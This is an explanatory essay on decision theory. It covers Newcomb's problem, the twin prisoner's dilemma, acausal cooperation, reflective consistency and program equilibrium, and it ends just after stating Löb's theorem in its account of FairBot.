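# Are acausal cooperation and reflective consistency both possible?

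## What do acausal cooperation and reflective consistency mean?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Rival decision theories agree about most choices, but they disagree when an agent's act is correlated with something the act cannot affect, such as the act of another agent who thinks the same way. Acausal cooperation arises in such cases, when agents with no causal influence on each other each act to the other's benefit because their decisions are related. An agent is reflectively consistent if, given the chance to replace its decision theory, it would choose to keep that theory. Some people think both are plainly possible and others think both are illusions, but the two groups often mean different things by "possible".

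The simplest example of acausal cooperation is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two agents are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), with the player's own payoff first. They account for everything the player cares about, including any concern for the copy.

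| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the copy cooperates with probability p. Cooperating brings the player 2p on average, while defecting brings 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defection is therefore better by exactly 1, whatever p is. On the other hand, the two players reason the same way from the same starting point, so they will make the same choice. This rules out the two cells of the table in which their choices differ. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so cooperation is better.

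The arithmetic is right in both calculations. The disagreement is over whether a player may treat the copy's action as fixed while she imagines changing her own.

### Newcomb's problem

The same conflict arises with a single player in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor is a being or machine that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. In the puzzle, the predictor sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. Its forecasts have been right 99% of the time. The predictor has already left, and the agent may now take box B alone or both boxes.

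One way to calculate the value of each choice is to treat it as evidence about what is in box B. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. If she takes both, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, or $11,000 on average, so by this calculation she should take only box B.

The causal calculation treats the contents of box B as fixed, because nothing she does now can change them. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, just as defecting against the copy scored 1 more than cooperating.

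*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In Lewis's version, each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the $1,000. Each prisoner's million therefore depends on her partner's choice, which she cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, it depends on a prediction of her own choice, which she cannot influence either. One good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch. The other prisoner serves as a replica, though usually a rough one.

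The replica can be rough, because the puzzle does not need a highly reliable predictor. Lewis calculated that, with these sums of money, evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand if the agent thinks the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable.

### The four decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) turns the second calculation into a general rule: choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

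U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

where the sum runs over "dependency hypotheses" K. Each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does, and u(A, K) is how good it would be to do A if K were true. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two, "box B is full" and "box B is empty". Their probabilities are the same whichever act she is weighing.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule behind the first calculation: choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. Its formula is

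V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

where O ranges over the possible outcomes and P(O | A) is the probability of an outcome on the supposition that she learns she has done A. Here the probabilities do shift with the act, and that shift is worth nearly a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. Against an exact copy, EDT gives cooperation a value of 2 and defection a value of 1.

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them. When an FDT agent imagines taking only box B, she imagines her decision function giving that output both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her. She therefore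 calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both boxes.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. An EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as does a CDT agent. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so the output of the agent's decision function does not affect it.

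To evaluate an act she will not choose, an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Nobody has a general method for working out what else would then be different, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even after it learns more. A policy assigns an act to every situation the agent might observe. McAllister formalizes UDT in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011). In this version, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible policy without looking at any input, picks the best one, f*, and does f*(X) when it receives input X.

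Ignoring what one has seen sounds perverse, even in the usual example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The other box always holds $1,000. CDT and EDT agents who see a million dollars in box B take both boxes, because they already know what the boxes contain. The predictor expects this, so they rarely see the million, and they average $11,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives an average of $990,010 for an agent who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. A UDT agent follows this policy, taking only box B even when it can see that both boxes are full.

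Choosing a whole policy also matters, and Dai's first version did not do it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of her that sees the other side chooses differently. If she picks her act for each side separately, she may settle on $10 because she expects her other self to choose $10, whereas she always gets $20 if she picks one policy for both sides.

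| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| **EDT** | box B only | both boxes | cooperate |
| **FDT** | box B only | box B only | cooperate |
| **UDT** | box B only | box B only | cooperate |

FDT and UDT agree in every case here. Neither has a full formal definition, which makes them hard to compare, but MacDermott and colleagues think they rest on much the same idea of what depends on a decision.

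### Copies, similar reasoners and strangers

Acausal cooperation relies on a logical correlation between two decisions, which exists because they come from the same or related computations. How much an agent has to assume about this correlation depends on who the other party is. It has to assume the least when the other party is an exact copy, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the set-up guarantees that the two acts match and the player knows this.

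Cooperation with a merely similar reasoner requires more. Douglas Hofstadter described such a case in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He had written to twenty friends, asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each; a lone defector would get $5 and the partner nothing. Each player would collect $57 if everyone chose C, but only $19 if everyone chose D.

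Hofstadter's friends were not copies of one another, but he argued that they did not need to be to make the same choice. If reasoning alone determines the answer, then everybody who reasons well will reach it, just as a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either all rational players choose C or all choose D, and each is better off if all choose C. He called this way of thinking superrational. It depends heavily on the premise that the players use nothing but reason and that reasoning leads to only one answer.

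A weaker premise can also favor cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who matches the player's act 90% of the time. If the player treats her own act as evidence about the opponent's, then with the payoffs above, cooperation has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

Acausal trade is acausal cooperation between agents with different aims, each giving the other something it values. According to LessWrong's page on acausal trade, the agents need not be alike and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Suppose one agent values only time and another only space, and each may find itself in a universe rich in the resource it has little use for. If each would spend that surplus on the other's aims, both do better on average. Neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Each has to estimate how likely it is that a suitable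 partner exists, what that partner wants and whether the partner's choice is correlated with its own. An agent cooperating with a copy of itself doesn't have to guess at any of this, so a person can accept cooperation with a copy and still think that trade with a stranger known only by inference is fantasy.

### Reflective and dynamic consistency

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which presents an early relative of FDT, calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes she had a different one. The main example is a CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor soon. If she keeps her rule, the predictor will foresee that she takes both boxes, and she will get $1,000. If she rewrites herself now to take only box B, this causes the predictor to fill the box, and she will get $1,000,000. By CDT's own standard, she should stop following CDT,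 at least for that problem.

Dynamic consistency is an older and narrower idea. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it makes the choice it earlier judged best to plan for that moment. Yudkowsky gives an example of inconsistency. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a die roll at noon gives someone with these preferences a 34% chance of reaching the first choice, where a switch determines which option she gets. The switch starts on the certain $2,400. Before noon, she will pay a penny to move it to the gamble. If the roll goes her way, she will pay another penny to move it back.

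Anyone who is dynamically inconsistent is also reflectively inconsistent, since she would like her later self to choose by another rule. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that reads an agent's thoughts and will kill the agent's daughter unless she picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. Picking the alphabetically first box in order to save her daughter does not count. Planning which box to take doesn't help her, so she has no plan to break later, but she has good reason to want a different way of choosing.

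Newcomb's problem is more contentious. A CDT agent would commit in advance to taking only box B, but without a commitment she would take both, which looks like a broken plan. Her defenders can reply that her preferences never reverse, because she always wants more money and only an early commitment affects the predictor. That reply does not answer the charge of reflective inconsistency, and they have no similar reply that does.

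Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, treats a theory that recommends its own replacement as "in some sense inconsistent". But the alphabetical threat would make almost any sensible agent want a new rule, so Yudkowsky counts a failure against a theory only if the problem is fair. He calls a problem fair if the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how she decides it.

### Three senses of "possible"

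In the weakest sense, a thing is possible if its description contains no contradiction. Acausal cooperation is possible in this sense, since two copies of a program that always cooperates will cooperate. Reflective consistency meets this standard just as easily. Yudkowsky mentions an agent who values her own way of thinking so highly that no sum of money could get her to change it; she is reflectively consistent, but only trivially. The hard questions about coherence concern how agents reason, such as whether an FDT agent can coherently suppose that a function has an output it cannot have.

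People who call acausal cooperation impossible usually mean that it is impossible for a rational agent, because cooperating would be a mistake. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the partners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. He could grant that two cooperating copies do better than two defecting ones and still hold that each cooperator passed up a larger payoff she could have had. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, similarly holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Schwarz about who ends up richer, but they count the million as evidence about which choice was rational.

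Finally, both ideas face practical limits. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or highly skilled predictors, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that others can copy or inspect an AI system's code or weights. They also note that an FDT agent has no known way, even in principle, to find out which facts depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky knew of no formal method for comparing whole decision algorithms by expected utility, so he could show that a theory fails to be reflectively consistent on a particular problem, but not that it would be consistent on all of them.

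A proof that two programs cooperate would answer the objection that acausal cooperation is contradictory, and an experiment might answer the objection that real players can't manage it. Lewis could have accepted both results and still defected.

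## Does your choice settle what your exact copy does?

Lewis would defect even against a partner certain to decide as he does, because the partner will defect or cooperate whatever Lewis does. More evidence that the players are alike cannot weaken this argument. It fails only if a player's choice settles her copy's choice in some sense that matters to a decision, even though no signal passes between the players.

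### Dominance and matching

The case for defecting feels strongest if we imagine that the player has a friend who can see which button the copy is about to press and who wants the player to get as much as possible. Whether the copy is about to cooperate or defect, the friend hopes the player will defect, because she would get 3 instead of 2 in the first case and 1 instead of 0 in the second. The player can work this out without asking, and it seems perverse to do the opposite of what a better-informed friend would want.

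But the friend also knows that if the copy is about to cooperate, the player is too, so what the friend hopes for won't happen.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his case for cooperating on the claim that your choice settles what your exact copy does. He imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it and put the copy so far away that light could not travel between the two before both have chosen. Both get exactly the same inputs, a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. If one of them wants some words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail. A system that thinks "even if he cooperates, I do better by defecting" is planning for an outcome in which the two choose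 differently, which cannot occur.

Carlsmith concludes that an agent can "control" events it does not cause, including events in the past. Suppose someone stores a copy of the system on Monday and leaves it unchanged. If the system makes a choice on Friday and the copy is then run on the same inputs, it will make the same choice. The system's choice on Friday changes nothing about Monday, but it settles what had been true of its program all along, much as any agent in a deterministic world settles a future that was already fixed.

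He also objects to the expected values CDT assigns. A CDT system that starts out 99% sure its copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But it can't average $10,000 by cooperating, because whenever it cooperates, it gets $1 million.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, had already made a similar argument about a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe. A man meets his mirror double, and when he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws a stone at another. Leslie admits that the man throws only one of the stones, but argues that he can ensure both birds die, and calls this "quasi-causing" the second death. The double also quasi-causes the man's throw, so "control" is an odd word for the relation, but the guarantee is no weaker for it.

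Leslie's best point is that the payoff table doesn't show that a player should defect without a further premise, that the other player's choice is independent of hers. Suppose an actor replaces the copy, watches the player and tries to press whatever she presses, usually with success. Her choice now causes his. The table still has the same four outcomes, and defection still scores higher against either of the actor's choices, but nobody should defect against him. For Lewis, causal independence is enough. Leslie thinks that guaranteeing an outcome is as good as causing it, and that two choices that cannot differ are not independent in the way the argument needs.

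### The causal theorist's reply

Causal theorists accept that the copies will match but deny that a decision should depend on this. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981) starts from the idea that someone weighing an act should ask what would happen if she performed it. Everyone agrees that "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates" is true. But a player who is in fact going to defect alongside her copy can deny that "if I were to cooperate, my copy would cooperate" is true. She can say that her copy would still defect and she would get 0.

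In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis adds that he relies only on ordinary counterfactuals and excludes "backtracking" ones, which reason from a supposed act to what must have come before it. People do backtrack in everyday speech. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But it also grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate that they mean the non-backtracking kind of conditional. English usage therefore cannot settle which conditional should guide action, so that choice needs a separate argument.

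Lewis thought that evidential reasoning amounts to "managing the news", which means choosing acts for what they reveal rather than what they cause. The objection sounds strong because people do manage the news, for instance by leaving a doctor's letter unopened. But EDT does not support that habit, since an unopened letter is no evidence of good health. Carlsmith goes further and argues that in a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, so a person who makes a sandwich also learns that this was always a world in which she would make one. It is hard to see why that should count against cooperating if it doesn't count against making sandwiches.

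One-boxers also ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis replied that he never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The twins can be described the same way. A defector whose copy defects could get only 0 or 1 and took 1, while a cooperator whose copy cooperates took 2 but could have had 3. Lewis's point about rewarding irrationality fits the twins less well, because nobody in Carlsmith's story predicts their choices and rewards them accordingly.

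Lewis did not think his reply should convince a one-boxer, because a predictor can reward people for being irrational by CDT's standard but not by EDT's. The predictor in Newcomb's problem does the first. Suppose a predictor instead announces that he will leave a million for anyone he predicts will choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Once the agent believes him, the rewarded choice becomes excellent news, so EDT favours it. The choice would then have to be both rational and irrational by the same standard, which is impossible. A causal theorist can therefore expect to be rational and poor, while an evidential theorist never has to accept that rational people can foresee such poverty. Both positions are consistent, and Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* defends the same verdict. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to break the standoff by having the causal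 theorist measure the wealth that choices create instead of the wealth people end up with. By that measure, two-boxing always adds $1,000, and defecting against a copy always adds 1. A one-boxer will answer that this measure takes the causal counterfactual for granted.

### Why correlation alone is not enough

If matching were all that mattered, it would matter in the smoking lesion problem too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that problem, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an agent who treats her act as evidence values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000. Taking both boxes and taking one box in Newcomb's problem have these same values. Yet it seems foolish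 to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid being the sort of person who has the lesion, because refraining can't change whether she has it.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and refraining. Yudkowsky counters by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments in advance. She would gladly commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before any cancer had spread, because the commitment wouldn't improve her health. So the problems differ even by CDT's standards. The twin case resembles Newcomb's problem in this respect, because a program that bound itself to cooperate before being copied would pass the commitment on to its copy. This doesn't yet show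 that an agent who made no commitment should act as if she had.

FDT distinguishes correlations that come from computing the same function from those that don't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. For example, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both compute addition, so if that function gave a different answer to a sum, both would show it. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. An FDT agent's choice and her copy's are linked like the answers, so she cooperates. Her smoking and the lesion are related only like the colours, so she also smokes.

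This is a better answer than EDT's if EDT forbids smoking. Some of EDT's defenders deny that it does, arguing that self-knowledge can remove the correlation, as Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. It is easy to say whether two systems compute the same function when they are exact copies, but it gets harder as they diverge.

### Supposing that a fixed program did something else

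A sceptic can extend the matching argument in a way its supporters would not like. If the program that the authorities copied defects on these inputs, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as the unequal outcomes. "If I had cooperated, my copy would have cooperated" then starts from a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "If I had cooperated, my copy would have defected" follows equally well.

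If this were a reason to stop deliberating, deterministic agents should never deliberate, since it applies to every choice they make. Such an agent doesn't know what it will choose until it has finished deliberating, and it works out its choice by comparing the options. This uncertainty is all an EDT agent needs in order to deliberate. She gives each act some probability, knows that her copy will do what she does, and considers what she would expect to happen if she learned that she would do each act. She never has to suppose something she has already ruled out.

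CDT and FDT each require a different further supposition. A CDT agent imagines that this one machine produces a different act while everything outside its causal influence stays the same. This is logically possible, because an electrical fault could cause it, but it is an odd thing for the agent to imagine, since she isn't deciding whether to malfunction. An FDT agent imagines that the function has a different output, so that every machine running it acts differently. This is closer to what deciding feels like, but the supposition is mathematically false. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible.

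Yudkowsky and Soares lack a general account of counterpossibles, so they consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used some other decision function. This still requires an impossible supposition, because Newcomb's predictor has modelled the function she actually uses, and she would have to imagine that model behaving differently from the function itself. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although that supposition may be a contradiction. But a mathematician weighing an open conjecture does not know the answer, which puts her in the EDT agent's position. FDT needs a supposition that still makes sense when the agent could work out that it is false.

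In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that there is no good model of supposing that a decision function gives a different answer from its actual one. Mathematicians who suppose there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including absurdities, which is how they refute the supposition. If FDT handled suppositions this way, then "if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would contain a round square" would be true. An agent who tries to block the absurdities has to stay certain of basic arithmetic while denying something it entails, so her degrees of belief violate the rules of probability. She also needs to know what else to hold fixed, such as whether her function would still give its usual answers to other problems.

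Schwarz wonders why FDT's defenders don't use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem". This would seem to work for exact copies, because if the program had been of the cooperating kind when the authorities copied it, the copy would cooperate too. But the supposition concerns what the program was like before it was copied, so it involves the backtracking that Lewis excluded.

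Schwarz thinks cooperating with the twin is a mistake for anyone who doesn't care about her. To build agents who do well together, he would make them care about each other. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who values her copy's winnings as much as her own scores 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for either unequal outcome and 2 for mutual defection, so cooperating is better by 1 whatever the copy does. Building agents this way is sensible, but it changes the problem, because the original payoffs already include everything the player cares about.

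### Determinism is a problem for CDT too

Philosophers have recently attacked CDT's own supposition. McNamara sets out the general problem in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if anything were different now, including the agent's own choice, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different.

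The philosopher Arif Ahmed turns this into counterexamples. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that she is free to choose between two bets and also that the past already contains a determining cause of whichever she takes. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to make her take Bet 2. The stakes might be these:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
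| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 is better whether P is true or false, so CDT favours Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. There is no possible history in which she wins $10. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should take Bet 2. The case has the same structure as the twin prisoner's dilemma, with her own past in place of the copy, and it doesn't require a predictor or exotic technology.

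In Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, an agent bets on the laws of nature. She has good evidence for a deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, and must raise her hand to affirm it or keep her hand down to deny it. The sensible answer is to affirm what the evidence supports. But, as Williamson and Sandgren (2021) explain in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is biased against affirming deterministic laws, so strongly that it has her deny Newtonian mechanics however confident she is of it. This is because, on the standard account, the laws would not have held if she had acted otherwise. Elga argues that no single way of supposing an act both gives the right answer here and recommends taking two boxes in a Newcomb problem tied to the same laws.

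In response, Williamson and Sandgren blame the standard account of counterfactuals and want to keep CDT. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, replaces that account with one on which the laws and the universe's initial conditions would have been the same had the agent chosen differently. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as a kind of predictor and rejects Elga's assumption that a causal theorist must use the same sort of supposition in both of his problems. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, revise CDT to deal with Ahmed's cases. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their version still recommends taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem, as a causal theory was meant to do.

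Cian Dorr argues that in a deterministic world the past depends counterfactually on the present. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* points out that a version of CDT built on such counterfactuals gives Ahmed's preferred answers. By the same reasoning, this version should also recommend cooperating with an exact deterministic copy. If the player had cooperated, the earlier state from which both twins developed would have been different, and the copy would have cooperated too. However, the theory would then rest on counterfactual dependence that runs through the past rather than on causation.

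### Spohn's causal route to one box

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing within a fully causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he had come to feel that the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality sounded like self-pity.

Spohn represents the decision separately from the act in the causal diagram. The usual diagram of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money, but none between the act and the prediction. Spohn adds an earlier node for the "decision situation", which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. This node causes the act. If it also causes the prediction, because the predictor has been observing what the agent is like, then deciding to take one box helps cause the million to be there. All the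 arrows run forwards in time. Deleting the decision node to simplify the diagram produces an arrow from the act to the prediction, but that arrow only reflects their common cause.

The model is easiest to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and drinking the toxin earns nothing extra. Someone who leaves the decision until noon the next day will see no reason to drink then, so they can't intend to by midnight. But someone who decides before midnight and treats the decision as final gets the money and then drinks.

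Spohn does not treat every correlation as relevant to a choice. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, he says to smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some separate route, a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

The weakness in Spohn's argument, as he admits, is that people facing Newcomb's boxes seem to decide after the prediction. He replies that they may have been committed all along without ever having thought about it, just as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa. This reply must also cover the twins, where it is harder to defend. If the two systems deliberate separately after the copying, each has its own decision node, and neither node causes the other's act. Spohn's reasoning supports cooperation only if the program already contained the relevant decision before it was copied.

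Spohn had also proposed the dependency equilibrium for games in 2003. Unlike standard game theory, it allows the players' acts to be correlated. It requires each act that a player might perform to be at least as good as the alternatives, given what each act indicates about the other player. Exact copies can expect a payoff of 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so mutual cooperation qualifies. Mutual defection also qualifies if the players believe that their acts are unrelated, so the concept allows cooperation but does not require it.

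### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which CDT agents couldn't blame their poverty on their options. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

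Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. It costs $1, so he loses $0.25 on average, when he could have kept his dollar. A CDT buyer buys anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 holds money if she predicted box 2 or neither, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. Likewise, the probability for box 2 is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. CDT therefore values that box at $1.50 or more, which is above its $1 price.

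*How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, an online exchange about the case, explains why a buyer who follows CDT does not stay out to avoid the expected loss. He should expect $0.75 if he buys the box, but CDT does not condition on the act. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the purchase was a bad one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects to lose $0.25 on that purchase. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

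The seller can profit even if she predicts the causal theorist only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will take, she can put $2.10 into the other one. He then values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth about $0.95 on average. He could try to avoid prediction by tossing a coin, but CDT never strictly prefers doing so, and a seller who can see him toss it can empty both boxes when he does. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, it can't avoid being predicted.

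Other causal theorists accept the losses. They already accept that a CDT agent would commit to one box before Newcomb's prediction and take both boxes after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that this change of mind is defensible, since the agent loses her influence over the box in between. But the buyer loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. He changes his mind only because CDT treats a choice he is making now differently from one he will make tomorrow.

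Modifying CDT is more promising. One proposal restricts the buyer to choices that still look best to him once he knows he is making them, but no choice in the Adversarial Offer meets that condition if he cannot randomise. Another has him follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves the $0.20 but doesn't help a buyer who faces only the Adversarial Offer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, and it is a stronger argument than asking two-boxers why they aren't rich, because the buyer could have declined to buy. They also describe a repair that keeps causal dominance. The buyer considers several probability distributions at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 probably is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys neither box, but he still takes both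 boxes in Newcomb's problem. He also still defects against an exact copy, because defecting yields 1 more on every distribution.

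## Can two programs be proved to cooperate?

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players know that they are alike only because the story stipulates it. Economists and computer scientists have studied a version in which the players can check. Each player writes a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). The programs play once, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. A defector faces no punishment, either from a court or in a later round.

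Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could have done better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In the ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. When programs can read each other, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are others.

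### Cooperating only with exact copies

McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 each described a program that compares its opponent's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two match character for character and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

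Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect over an extra space or a stray comment. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, but they defect on each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but it would cover only those she had thought of.

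A program would do better to respond to its opponent's behavior than to the exact text of its opponent's code. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and copy its output, but if both players submit such a program, each run starts another and neither program ever outputs anything.

### Löb's theorem

FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev first worked out how FairBot plays against itself, and Barasz and colleagues published the result.

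Two FairBots can be proved to cooperate, but most people expect them to defect. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of the question. All of them either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

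In fact the FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ exists in PA. Löb's theorem is then:

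If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

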